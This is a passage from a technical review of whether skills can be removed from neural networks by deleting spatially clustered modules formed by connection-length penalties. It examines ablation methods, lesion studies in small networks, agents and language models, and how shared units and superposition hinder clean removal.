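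Béna then found the modules with the Louvain algorithm, replaced each module's activations with their mean for a single time step, and measured how much accuracy fell for each function. The specialization score was

$$S = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log N}$$

where p gives the share of the damage that falls on each of the N functions, and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the damage is spread. The score is 1 if disabling the module harms only one function and 0 if it harms all of them equally. With four functions, a module that does 70% of its damage to one and 10% to each of the others scores about 0.32.

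Penalizing distance changed the average score by at most about 0.001 in any layout, and the largest change was a decrease. A similar score, which measured how much each function depended on a single module, rose by at most 0.019. The networks with a distance penalty were more modular and performed better on sequences longer than those in training, but their modules did not correspond more closely to functions.

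Béna notes that Zhang and colleagues, using similar measures, did report a clear match between structure and function in 2025, but suggests that the task explains the difference. In the grid task, finding the next cell and applying its function are closely intertwined, whereas the navigation agents, whose modules did match their activity, had inputs and actions that separate naturally by axis of movement. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) argues that forcing weights into clusters reduces accuracy and fails to give the clusters meaningful roles. The navigation results suggest that this claim is too broad, but a developer can't assume that a cluster has a single function without testing it.

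### Starting from the skill

A developer can also start with a behaviour and look for the neurons that produce it. Nainani did this with activation patching when comparing BIMT with four other training methods. To find the neurons that detect closed loops, Nainani ran the network on an image of an 8 and recorded every activation, then ran it on a 3 and copied in one activation at a time from the first run. If copying a neuron's activation moves the output toward the output for the 8, that neuron probably helps detect loops. The highest-ranked neurons in each layer form the circuit. Nainani repeated the search for straight lines, using pairs such as 4 and 9.

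The quality measure is the distance between the circuit's output and the full network's, so lower is better. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Higher sparsity means the circuit has fewer connections.

| Training method | Distance, loops | Distance, lines | Search time, loops | Sparsity, loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 93.8 s | 98.6% |
| L1 with length penalty | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 94.3 s | 98.2% |
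| L1 with swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 94.8 s | 96.3% |
| L1 only | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 94.3 s | 95.5% |
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 95.4 s | 86.4% |

BIMT scored best on both tasks, but its advantage over the other three penalized networks is small. For lines, its confidence interval overlaps with all of theirs. The loop circuit from the BIMT network classified 97.04% of the 3s and 8s correctly, against 96.08% for the circuit from the L1 network. The search was less than 2% faster than in the network with no penalty, and training with swaps took about one and a half times the memory. The distance measure also doesn't adjust for the size of a network's outputs, so part of the large gap between the last row and the others may come from larger outputs.

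A circuit that reproduces a skill may be a poor target for deletion. Circuit discovery looks for neurons that are enough to reproduce a behaviour, but a developer who wants to remove a skill needs neurons that the skill depends on and that other skills don't use. The neurons that detect loops, for example, may also help detect lines. Nainani warns that training for sparsity might leave a network with neurons that respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs, which would make this problem worse. The ranking also doesn't account for position, so the numbers don't show whether the neurons in a circuit are close together.

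### Choosing how to disable the module

The developer can disable the chosen neurons in several ways, which can give very different results. Suppose a chosen neuron computes h = ReLU(x + 10), where x is equally likely to be −1 or 1. Its output is 9 or 11, with a mean of 10. A retained neuron receives this output through a connection of weight 1 and has a bias of −10, which cancels the mean.

| Operation | Signal received | Mean squared error |
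|---|---|---|
| None | 9 or 11 | 0 |
| Set the output to zero, or delete the neuron | 0 | 101 |
| Replace the output with its mean | 10 | 1 |
| Overwrite all the neuron's parameters with −50 | 0 | 101 |
| Reverse the sign of the outgoing weight | −9 or −11 | 404 |

The neuron's only information about x is whether its output is 9 or 11, and losing that information adds 1 to the error. The other 100 comes from removing the constant that the retained neuron's bias had cancelled. In general, the error from zeroing is the variance of the output plus the square of its mean. If the retained neuron is a ReLU and its other inputs never add up to more than 10, it always outputs 0 after the zeroing.

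In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two sources of damage from replacing a component's output: "deletion", the loss of information, and "spoofing", the disturbance from an unsuitable replacement value. To separate them, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences that it should complete with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the component's mean output. Most of the damage from zeroing was therefore spoofing. The components were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, so these percentages may not hold for spatial clusters.

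*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes the same problem in transformers. Every component writes to the shared residual stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later ones inputs unlike any they received in training. In that work, circuits needed more components to maintain performance when the components outside them were zeroed than when those were replaced with their mean.

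Spoofing distorts all three tests of skill removal. It makes the target skill look more thoroughly forgotten than it is, and it adds avoidable collateral damage. A skill damaged mainly by spoofing could also return quickly in a relearning test. In the example, brief retraining could eliminate 100 of the 101 units of error by changing one bias.

A developer can delete the neuron and still avoid most of this error. If the neuron's mean output is μ and its connection to the retained neuron has weight w, adding wμ to the retained neuron's bias has the same effect as replacing the output with its mean. The developer can then delete the neuron and its weights. It makes sense to calculate the mean on retain data, because the remaining network has to work on those inputs. Replacing activations while the model runs would leave the original weights in the file, and anyone with a copy could use them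 again.

To learn what each module did, Soligo and colleagues changed its parameters in two ways. One was to disable the module by overwriting all its parameters with −50. This turns the neurons off in a ReLU network with positive inputs, but their agents' inputs are positions relative to the agent, which can be negative. In the example above, an input of −2 would produce an activation of (−50)(−2) − 50 = 50, and the outgoing weight of −50 would turn that into a signal of −2,500. Such a signal could suppress an action, whereas deleting the module would only withdraw its contribution. Any connection that still leads out of the module could also carry extreme values into the rest of the network. The researchers suggest changing activations instead of parameters in more complex networks, where modules are likely to be less independent and their outputs need to stay within a normal range.

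They also reversed the sign of every parameter in a module. This is a useful test of what the module does, because an agent that starts moving the wrong way along one axis is clearer evidence than one that merely performs worse. But reversing the signs removes nothing, since the reversed signal in the example still shows whether x was −1 or 1, and reversing them again restores the original network exactly.

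### Each trained network needs its own search

A developer has to find the module again in each later model, since even noise of 10⁻⁶ in the starting weights changed the final wiring in the modulo 59 experiment. Liu and colleagues suspect that training has many branching points, where a tiny difference can lead to a different solution. When they used entirely different random starting weights, the modules varied widely in form. Most of the networks had an odd number of modules, which fits the researchers' idea that the modules vote on the answer.

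The navigation agents were more consistent. Soligo and colleagues found the same arrangement of modules across training runs in both obstacle tasks, but two arrangements in the key task. In one of these, training had disconnected one of the four actions from the rest of the network, but the agent could still choose that action when the other three scored lower. The order the algorithm lists the modules in also varies, so the first module may control left and right in one network and up and down in another. The developer has to identify each module's function again before deleting it, even when the layout looks familiar.

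## What the ablation studies found

Most of the evidence on deleting clusters formed by a length penalty comes from two small experiments. In one, researchers disabled parts of a network that adds numbers, and in the other, parts of agents that move around small grids. Lesion studies of vision networks, multitask networks and language models help judge these results, although most used a different spatial penalty or none.

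### Three modules for one skill

Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two whole numbers modulo 59, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. The network represented each number by 32 adjustable values and passed the pair through two hidden layers. After training, it was 100% accurate, and its wiring formed three branches, which the researchers labelled A, B and C. Disabling A reduced accuracy to 15.25%, disabling B to 29.33%, and disabling C to 33.67%.

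Random guessing would be right 1.7% of the time (1 in 59), so even the most damaging cut left accuracy at nine times chance. The cut therefore only partly passes the forgetting test. The retention test doesn't apply because the network had no other skill to retain.

Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters who correct one another's errors by majority. The network's accuracies after each module is removed rule out a literal majority vote. If the right answer needed two votes out of three, at least two modules would have to vote correctly on every question. The modules run in parallel, so removing the other one shouldn't change how those two vote. The network would then answer every question correctly after at least one of the three removals, and the three accuracies would add up to at least 100%, but they add up to 78.25%.

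More likely, each module supplies partial evidence and the output adds it up. In modules A and B the 59 numbers lie around a circle, and earlier work had found that networks solve this task with trigonometric identities. Suppose a module scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the correct one. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours on the circle score 0.994, so a small error anywhere in the network can change the network's answer. If a second module's circle puts consecutive numbers eight positions apart, the correct answer's total score is 2 and the closest wrong answer's is 1.68, which widens the gap from 0.006 to 0.32. If a developer deletes the second module, the network may often answer incorrectly, even though the remaining module works as well as before.

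A module that is clearly visible in the wiring diagram may therefore hold only part of a skill. Removing addition from this network would require deleting all three branches.

The network that learned two formulas with no shared inputs would have been a better candidate for removing a single skill, since deleting one of its two modules should remove one formula and leave the other almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues report no such test. They did disable single connections in the network that separates two interlocking crescents, and found that removing any one could cause misclassifications. When a network is this sparse, damage to almost any part hurts performance, so a drop in accuracy after a cut is weak evidence that the deleted part had a special role.

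### Agents that lose an axis of movement

Soligo and colleagues came closer to removing one ability while keeping another. They disabled modules in three of their trained agents by overwriting the modules' parameters with −50, then recorded each agent's behaviour over 10,000 episodes. One agent was trained on the three-dimensional obstacle task (a 3 × 3 × 2 grid) and the other two on the key task (a 4 × 4 grid). They call these "example networks" and don't explain how they chose them from the ten agents trained in each setting, so the modules in these three may be more cleanly separated than usual.

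Disabling a module made the agent choose moves along one axis less often. In the obstacle agent, the share of forward and backward moves fell by 83%. In the key agent trained with a strong length penalty, the share of up and down moves fell by 95%. The key agent trained with a weak penalty showed falls of 91% for up and down and 42% for left and right. (The full results in the paper's appendix imply slightly different figures of 82%, 95%, 90% and 44%.)

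The table gives values for all seven modules before and after the cut. Return is the success rate. The number of moves per episode follows from how often a move ended the episode.

| Agent | Axis of the disabled module | Share of moves on that axis | Moves on that axis per episode | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | forward/backward | 36.1% → 6.3% | 1.0 → 1.6 | 0.77 → 0.40 |
| Obstacles | left/right | 42.6% → 6.2% | 1.1 → 0.9 | 0.77 → 0.45 |
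| Obstacles | up/down | 21.3% → 6.0% | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.77 → 0.53 |
| Keys, strong penalty | up/down | 51.0% → 2.4% | 1.3 → 1.3 | 0.94 → 0.35 |
| Keys, strong penalty | left/right | 49.0% → 3.0% | 1.3 → 1.5 | 0.94 → 0.39 |
| Keys, weak penalty | up/down | 50.1% → 4.8% | 1.4 → 2.0 | 0.99 → 0.40 |
| Keys, weak penalty | left/right | 49.9% → 28.0% | 1.4 → 20.5 | 0.99 → 0.16 |

The falls in share depend on how long the episodes last. Before the cut, the key agent with the strong penalty averaged 2.6 moves per episode. With its up/down module disabled, it averaged about 54, nearly all of them left or right. The share of up and down moves fell by 95%, but their number per episode hardly changed. For five of the seven modules, the number of moves on the affected axis rose. The ablations only partly pass the forgetting test, because the agent could still move along the affected axis, although at any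 given moment it was much less likely to do so and often wandered along the other axis instead.

Retention is harder to judge, because reaching the target usually takes movement along more than one axis. In the key task, an agent that can move only left and right still succeeds when the correct key is in its own row. If the agent and the key start in random cells, this happens in 3 cases out of 15, or 20%. The agent with the strong penalty reached the correct key in 35% of episodes with one module disabled and 39% with the other, so it evidently could still move along the intact axis and, to some extent, the disabled one. The agent with the weak penalty did worse. With its left/right module disabled, it succeeded in only 16% of episodes, although up and down movement alone should have been enough for nearly 20%, so the cut probably caused some collateral damage. A cleaner retention test would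 use only episodes where the target lies straight along the intact axis.

Soligo and colleagues point out that a smaller proportion of moves in the obstacle task ended in failure after the cut, and conclude that the remaining modules could still make good decisions. But the ablated agents also made many more moves. With the forward/backward module disabled, the average episode grew from 2.6 moves to about 25, and the share of episodes that ended in failure rose from 23% to 60%. Some of those failures came from the 100-move limit, but with an average of about 25 moves, at most a quarter of episodes could have reached it. So at least 35% of episodes must have ended in a collision, compared with at most 23% before the cut, even though the agent collided less often per move.

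In the obstacle agent, reversing the sign of a module's parameters did more harm than disabling the module. Reversal cut the average return by 73%. Soligo and colleagues report a 36% fall from disabling a module, although the returns in their appendix work out to 40%. In the key agent with the weak penalty, disabling did more harm, leaving returns of 0.40 and 0.16, while reversing the same modules left 0.57 and 0.49.

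In the key agent with the strong penalty, the ratio of successes to failures resulting from up and down moves was 37:1 with the agent intact, 9:1 with the up/down module disabled, and 1:103 with the module's signs reversed. With the signs reversed, most failures were probably episodes that ran out of time, not visits to the wrong key. 99% of the agent's moves were up or down, and about one in a hundred of them ended in failure, which is what the limit of 100 moves would produce.

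### Is an axis of movement a skill?

Hardly anyone would want to remove an agent's ability to move up and down, because it serves nearly every goal the agent could have, much as grammar serves nearly every use of a language model. In the key task, a developer would more plausibly want an agent that fetches one key and never the other. No module in these networks corresponds to fetching a particular key. Both axis modules depended on which key was the target at every penalty strength that Soligo and colleagues tried, so deleting either module would make the agent worse at fetching both keys.

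Soligo and colleagues found a behaviour worth removing in an agent that plays Pong. Its network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons and formed a single module, since the paddle moves along only one axis. The length penalty made the network sparse enough for the researchers to see that the agent relied heavily on the position of its opponent's paddle. During training the opponent always followed the ball, so its position was a good guide to where the ball was, but the agent would play badly against an opponent that behaved differently. The researchers fixed this by removing the opponent's position from the inputs and training new agents, which performed only slightly worse. They did not try to cut the reliance out of the trained network.

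### Vision networks with a spatial layout

A network that recognizes several kinds of image has skills that are easier to tell apart. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2022), in *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex*, trained a network to recognize 100 categories each of faces, objects and scenes. After a standard image-processing network came three layers arranged on 32 × 32 grids. The penalty on a connection of length D and weight w was

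$$D^2 \cdot \frac{w^2}{1 + w^2}$$

The network developed clusters that responded mainly to faces, objects or scenes. But penalizing connection length did not produce much spatial organization by itself. The researchers also had to restrict the signs of the connections, mainly by requiring those from one layer to the next to be excitatory, so they could only increase the activity of the neurons they reached. The penalty may have fallen short partly because the researchers trained with gradient descent and, unlike BIMT, did not swap neurons. A developer can't count on a length penalty alone to produce clusters in a larger network.

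Blauch and colleagues describe the result as strongly specialized but not fully modular. Deleting the face cluster from such a network should therefore impair face recognition most, but also impair object and scene recognition somewhat. Their penalty also allows strong links between clusters, because it levels off for large weights. Raising a weight from 3 to 30 increases their penalty by only about 11%, while BIMT's penalty would rise tenfold.

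In their early work with a length penalty, Jacobs and Jordan trained a network to identify both an object and its location. They placed the outputs for the two tasks apart, and the network's internal neurons also separated by task. Plaut and Behrmann later used a similar model to explain why the brain areas for words and faces lie where they do. Both models suggest that a developer could influence where a skill develops by choosing the positions of its inputs and outputs. But this helps only if the skills have different inputs or outputs, and a language model uses the same inputs and outputs for virology and cooking.

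*End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* reports a lesion test on vision networks with a spatial penalty on differences between neighbouring units rather than on connection length. The researchers deleted 25% of the units, choosing either regions where neighbours preferred the same features or regions where preferences were mixed. At one penalty strength, deleting the mixed regions reduced accuracy from 0.359 to 0.102. At a weaker penalty, accuracy fell from 0.345 to 0.211 when they deleted mixed regions and to 0.305 when they deleted uniform ones.

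These figures measure accuracy over all categories, so they can't show whether one skill was lost while the others remained. They do show that cuts of the same size can have very different effects depending on their location. They also suggest that units in a uniform region can substitute for one another. If so, a developer who removes only part of a cluster could leave most of the skill it serves intact.

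### Lesions in networks without positions

Liu, Khona and colleagues used 20 tasks for their BIMT network that allow a more direct test of forgetting and retention, but they did not lesion the network. The neuroscientists who devised the tasks did disable groups of neurons with similar activity, but the 256 hidden neurons in their recurrent networks had no assigned positions.

In two of the tasks, the network receives two streams of information and a separate input that signals which one to base its decision on. One group of neurons was active mainly when the first stream mattered, another mainly when the second stream mattered, and a shared group in both cases. Disabling the group for either stream made the network fail the task that depended on that stream, without impairing the others. Disabling the shared group impaired performance on every decision task.

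The cuts to the two specialized groups pass both the forgetting and retention tests, which makes this the clearest success among these studies. The input that selects one stream strongly inhibits the group for the other, so the neurons that were cut were already inactive on the retain data. Removing them therefore preserved the other skill, regardless of where they were located. Position would help only if a length penalty made this kind of specialization more common, and in Béna's experiments it didn't.

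Clusters often correspond to a step that several tasks share. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* describes lesions to six clusters in a multitask network. One lesion damaged only the tasks in which the network has to wait before responding. The network's activity was much the same as before while it took in the stimulus, but was disrupted once it had to respond. Disabling another cluster, which was active when the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, had little effect on tasks that required a response toward it. A developer could delete either cluster and keep many tasks, but could not remove just one of the delayed tasks by deleting the first.

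*Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* adds a test of whether a cluster of neurons can perform a task alone. Its network has 256 neurons that communicate in brief pulses, as biological neurons do. To find out which tasks needed each cluster, the researchers disabled it by setting its outgoing weights to zero and measured the error on each task over 200 trials. They also ran each cluster with the links from all the others cut, to see whether it was enough by itself. Someone removing a skill needs to run this second test on the neurons that remain, since they may be enough to perform the skill. The researchers also found that a cluster could matter much more to a task when the information came through one input stream rather than the other. Testing whether a skill is gone with only one kind of input could therefore give a misleading result.

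### Language models and the missing controls

No one appears to have trained a large language model with a BIMT-style length penalty, so there is no known test of deleting a spatially localized module from one. Lesion tests of models trained with other spatial losses, such as TopoLM, are also hard to find. But several groups have disabled parts of ordinary language models to imitate aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Broca's aphasia makes speech halting, while Wernicke's aphasia leaves it fluent but strips it of meaning.

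Parts of a model that matter for Broca's aphasia often matter for Wernicke's aphasia too. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes searches for sets of attention heads whose removal produces each type. The sets for the two types shared 517 heads in all, about three times the 165 expected by chance, and the overlap exceeded chance in 11 of 13 pairs. The researchers searched separately with a task about the Cinderella story and a task about making a sandwich. A set of heads that produced the intended deficit in one task rarely did so in the other. A developer who picks neurons using one kind of forget data could likewise find that the skill survives in a different setting.

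These studies also include controls that the two main experiments on length penalties lack. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) compares targeted lesions with random ones of the same size. When the researchers asked models how they were today, random lesions to 2% of the units left the replies largely coherent, while targeted lesions made them repetitive, minimal or off-topic. This example covers only one prompt, but random lesions of equal size are the right control. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) likewise compares an intact model with one that lost selected parameters and one that lost random parameters. The researchers spread the selected parameters proportionally across layers so that breaking a single critical layer would not cause most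 of the damage.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Soligo and colleagues report a random lesion for comparison. Suppose that disabling a module of ten neurons reduces accuracy on the target skill from 95% to 20%, and disabling ten random neurons reduces it to 40% on average. Then only 20 of the 75 points lost are due to the choice of neurons. The random neurons should come from those still in use, since deleting neurons that training has already disconnected has no effect. The addition network and the grid agents had few connections left, so random cuts might have done nearly as much harm as the chosen ones.

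The number of lesions is also small. Liu and colleagues give accuracies after removal for one addition network, although they drew the wiring of several others. Soligo and colleagues give results for seven modules in three agents. By comparison, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports 112,426 scored records from Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. The researchers disabled seven kinds of weight matrix, layer by layer and at five levels of severity. That was enough to describe which symptoms each kind of damage tends to cause. Seven modules are too few for that, especially because different training runs can produce different wiring.

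The two main experiments also did not test relearning. In the aphasia work, *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) came closest to doing so. It used a mixture-of-experts model, a language model divided into many small subnetworks, or experts, only a few of which process each word. Disabling a single expert lowered performance in 551 cases on tests of meaning and in 1,020 cases on a test of grammar. Since many of the effects were small and stable, the researchers concluded that the work is spread across many experts. They then disabled experts in batches, sparing a core group so that the damage would stay specific to one kind of aphasia, and retrained the model to see how much of the lost ability returned.

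A relearning test would also take little compute on the small networks. Cutting any one of the addition network's three modules leaves the other two, and if those still place the numbers around their circles, a little retraining might restore the lost accuracy. For the grid agents, one could count how many frames of training an ablated agent needs to recover its lost axis, and compare that with the number needed by an agent of the same size that had never learned to use that axis.

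## Why shared hidden units make a clean cut difficult

Deleting a neuron removes its output from every skill that uses it. In most networks, researchers can only measure the resulting damage. They can calculate it for the formula tasks that Liu and colleagues gave their networks, because the formulas determine the correct outputs and the inputs are drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1.

### Three formula tasks

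The first task has two outputs with no inputs in common:

$$y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4), \qquad y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3$$

BIMT split this network into two separate strips. If a developer deletes the strip for y₁ and fixes that output at its mean, the error in y₁ equals the variance of y₁, which is 4/45 + 1/2, or about 0.59, while y₂ stays as accurate as before. The deleted strip also contained everything the network had learned to compute from x₂ and x₄, so the network would have to relearn y₁ almost from scratch. This cut should pass all three tests unless faint connections between the strips carry some of the signal.

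In the second task, the outputs overlap:

$$y_1 = x_1^2, \qquad y_2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2, \qquad y_3 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$$

Liu and colleagues found only three active neurons in the last hidden layer, one for each squared input. The mean of x² is 1/3 and its variance is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, or about 0.089. Replacing the x₁² unit with its mean adds a mean squared error of 4/45 to each of the three outputs, roughly a thousand times the trained network's test loss. Replacing the x₃² unit adds the same error to y₃ alone. The table gives the share of each output's variance that the network loses.

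| Unit replaced by its mean | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| x₂² | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| x₃² | 0% | 0% | 33% |

Cutting the x₁² unit removes y₁ completely, but it also removes half of y₂'s variance and a third of y₃'s. Cutting the x₃² unit leaves y₁ and y₂ intact, but y₃ keeps two-thirds of its variance. To remove y₃ completely, the developer would have to cut all three units, which would also remove y₁ and y₂.

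Part of the difficulty comes from the tasks themselves. Any network that correctly computes y₂ = x₁² + x₂² will return y₁ = x₁² when x₂ is zero, so no method can remove y₁ and fully preserve y₂. The same is true for a network of any size if the retained skill includes the target skill as a special case.

The modularity index Q is a poor indicator of whether a skill can be cut out cleanly. Liu and colleagues report an average Q over five training runs of 0.58 for the task with independent outputs and 0.54 for the task with shared squares, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Their highest value, 0.63, came from a network that combines permutations of four objects and has only one skill to remove.

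The third task asks for the sum and the difference of two products:

$$y_1 = x_1x_4 + x_2x_3, \qquad y_2 = x_1x_4 - x_2x_3$$

Liu and colleagues describe two parallel modules in this network but do not explain what each one computes. If each computes one product, deleting either module removes half the variance of each output. If each computes one output, a developer could delete one and keep the other. The first possibility is more likely, because the second would require the network to compute both products twice, which would increase the penalty. Disabling one module and checking both outputs would show which is correct.

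### Cutting only the outgoing connections

The developer could keep the x₁² unit and delete only its connection to y₁. As in the earlier network with three hidden neurons, this leaves the other outputs unchanged but only suppresses the skill, because the unit still computes x₁².

Cutting along a rotated axis, as Saha and colleagues did to separate tasks in their tanh network, has the same weakness here. Suppose the two modules in the third task compute the products p and q. If the developer keeps only the difference p − q in the last hidden layer, y₂ is unchanged and y₁ becomes zero. Deleting a whole module could not do this. But the earlier neurons still compute p and q separately, so relearning y₁ only requires reconnecting them.

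Larger models show signs of the same problem. *Unlearning Isn’t Deletion* (2025) compares the activations of language models before and after unlearning, and argues that performance on a task can collapse while the features behind it remain largely intact.

### Why the length penalty favours sharing

It would help if the length penalty encouraged each skill to have its own copy of a feature, but it often does the opposite. Suppose two neurons need the same feature from the layer below, each through a connection of weight w, and they are a fraction Δ of the layer's width apart. One shared unit can sit directly below the first neuron. Its connection to the second is then longer by AΔ, which adds AΔ|w| to the penalty. A second copy of the unit, directly below the second neuron, would avoid that extra length but would need its own incoming connections, at a cost of C. Sharing is cheaper when

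$$A\Delta|w| < C$$

With A = 2, |w| = 1 and C = 1, a copy is worthwhile only if the two neurons are more than half the layer's width apart. This follows from Liu and colleagues' penalty, though they don't make the calculation themselves.

The weights in the task with three squares favour sharing even more. Liu and colleagues report that the network approximates each square as

$$x^2 \approx 0.35\,\sigma\big[1.41\,\sigma(2.64x) + 1.99\,\sigma(-1.80x + 0.05)\big]$$

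where σ is a smooth relative of the ReLU called SiLU. Each square therefore takes two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second. The weights and bias leading into these three neurons add up to 7.89. Even if every connection had the minimum length of 0.1, a complete copy would cost 0.789. Sharing costs 2 × 0.35 × Δ, which is less than 0.7 at any distance within the layer. A real copy would cost still more, because some of its connections would have to run sideways to reach the same input.

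The calculation holds the weights fixed, but a ReLU network can rebalance a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights without changing its output. If it does this to minimize the penalty, and each copy has its own inputs directly below it, sharing gives a lower penalty only when AΔ < 2y\*. With A = 2 and y\* = 0.1, Δ must be less than a tenth of the layer's width. But two copies of a feature use the same inputs. If those inputs sit together below the first neuron, the second copy's connections have to span the distance anyway, so sharing gives a lower penalty however far apart the neurons are.

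Swapping strengthens the tendency to share units. When two users of a shared unit are far apart, moving one closer to the other usually shortens the wiring, so the search tends to bring them together. That reduces Δ and leaves even less reason to copy the unit. Two skills may therefore end up in one tight cluster because they depend on the same unit, and a developer who mistakes the cluster for a single skill and cuts it out would delete both.

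### Sharing lasts longest near the input

As Soligo and colleagues increased the penalty on their navigation agents, the modules first separated in the second and third layers of weights, while the first layer still supplied features to several modules. In the obstacle tasks, a strong enough penalty made the modules fully independent. In the key task, the modules always shared the input that identifies the target key, because the agent can't solve the task without it.

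Sharing an input does less harm than sharing a hidden unit. Deleting the left/right module removes that module's connections to the input for the key's identity, while the up/down module keeps its own. If a hidden unit processed the key's identity for both modules, deleting it would damage both.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, measured the same pattern without any penalty on length. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to compute five functions of two binary numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). They estimated how much removing each weight would change each output, to see which functions the weight served, and then scored each layer by how much its important weights concentrated on single functions.

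Without an L1 penalty, the median scores after 5,000 training passes were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 from the first layer to the third. A moderate penalty raised the second and third to 0.44 and 0.48. A penalty five times as strong raised the third to 0.88, but the first layer remained only weakly specialized. Shi and colleagues suggest that early layers process inputs that all the functions need, and that later layers transform the signals so that the functions are easier to separate.

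The design of their network may have made the later layers easier to divide, because each function had its own block of outputs. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) found that in networks that learned both addition and multiplication, the two operations shared many weights in the input and output layers. The experimenters used a learned mask to identify the weights that one operation needed. When they inverted the mask to keep only the other weights, the network performed poorly. Language models also use the same outputs for every subject, so their last layers may be as hard to divide as their first.

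A strip that is separate near the output may therefore share hidden units with its neighbour in earlier layers. If a developer cut only the separate part, the shared features below it would survive and could make the target skill easy to relearn.

### More features than neurons

Two skills can also share a neuron when they have no computation in common. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as x₁² or the fact that a text is in Spanish. A network that needs to represent more features than it has neurons cannot give every feature its own neuron. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that such a network represents features as overlapping directions in activation space. Each feature is then spread across several neurons that also help represent other features.

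Take two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and three features. Each feature produces a pair of activations:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

To detect a feature, the network multiplies the current activations by that feature's pair, adds the two products and applies a ReLU. If only f₁ is present, the sums for the three features are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. If f₁ and f₂ are both present, the sum for each is only 1/2, so the arrangement works best when features rarely occur together.

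The table gives the strength with which the network detects each feature when it is the only one present.

| Deleted neuron | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| first | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| second | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Deleting the first neuron removes f₁, and the other two features lose a quarter of their strength. If the target is f₂, deleting either the first or the second neuron doesn't work. Without the first, f₂ keeps three-quarters of its strength. Without the second, f₂ and f₃ produce identical activations, so they become indistinguishable. A cut along the direction of f₂ would remove it completely, but the other two features would again lose a quarter of their strength.

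A shortage of neurons is only one possible explanation for why some neurons respond to unrelated inputs. Michaud and colleagues note that in some architectures, nothing pushes features to align with individual neurons. Nainani warns that sparse training could produce more neurons that respond to unrelated inputs, which fits the superposition hypothesis because fewer active neurons would have to represent the same number of features.

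### Skills built from other skills

Some skills share units because one is a component of the other. One of Liu and colleagues' networks computed the distance between two points:

$$y = \sqrt{(x_1 - x_2)^2 + (x_3 - x_4)^2}$$

In one of the network's later hidden layers, only one neuron was active, and its output closely followed the squared distance, which is the sum under the square root. If another output also needed the squared distance, deleting that neuron would disrupt both outputs.

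Michaud and colleagues tested how strongly learning can depend on such components. In their task, the network receives a string of zeros and ones and reports the parity of certain bits, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Each subtask has its own set of bits, and control bits at the start of the string determine which subtask applies. If several control bits are on, the network reports the parity of all their sets combined.

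The main experiment had four subtasks of four bits each, so the combined task involved 16 bits. The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons on the four subtasks and the combined task, in equal proportions. Of 40 networks, 27 learned the combined task within two billion training examples, and most of those needed no more than 200 million. When they trained on the combined task alone, none of the 40 networks learned it within two billion examples.

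Michaud and colleagues think the first hidden layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them, so the network never has to learn the parity of 16 bits directly. Results from networks with only one hidden layer support this explanation. These networks learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 learned the combined task. Widening the single layer to match the two-layer network's parameter count didn't help, and only 16 of 40 succeeded.

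If the networks do work this way, a developer can't delete the neurons for a small task and keep the combined one. The developer could remove the combined task by deleting the second-layer neurons that put the small parities together, but all the components would remain. The training results suggest that a network learns the combined task far faster when it can also learn those components.

A composite skill can sometimes be rebuilt from its components without new learning. Shi and colleagues extracted the sets of weights that served individual functions in their networks and, by connecting them through different pathways, reconstructed one of the composite computations the network had learned without changing any weights. The user of an ablated network might be able to do something similar by asking for each component separately and combining the answers.

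Michaud and colleagues call their parity task fairly contrived, and point out that developers can train many narrow systems on narrow data. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from broad text data. It is an open question how often a language model's dangerous skills depend on harmless ones in this way.

### Skills that mix without needing to

A second version of the parity task tests whether unrelated skills use separate neurons. It has six subtasks of three bits each, divided into two groups of three subtasks, and each group has its own combined task. The groups use different bits, so the problem doesn't require them to share neurons. But when Michaud and colleagues disabled neurons one at a time, they found that some mattered for most of the subtasks, across both groups.

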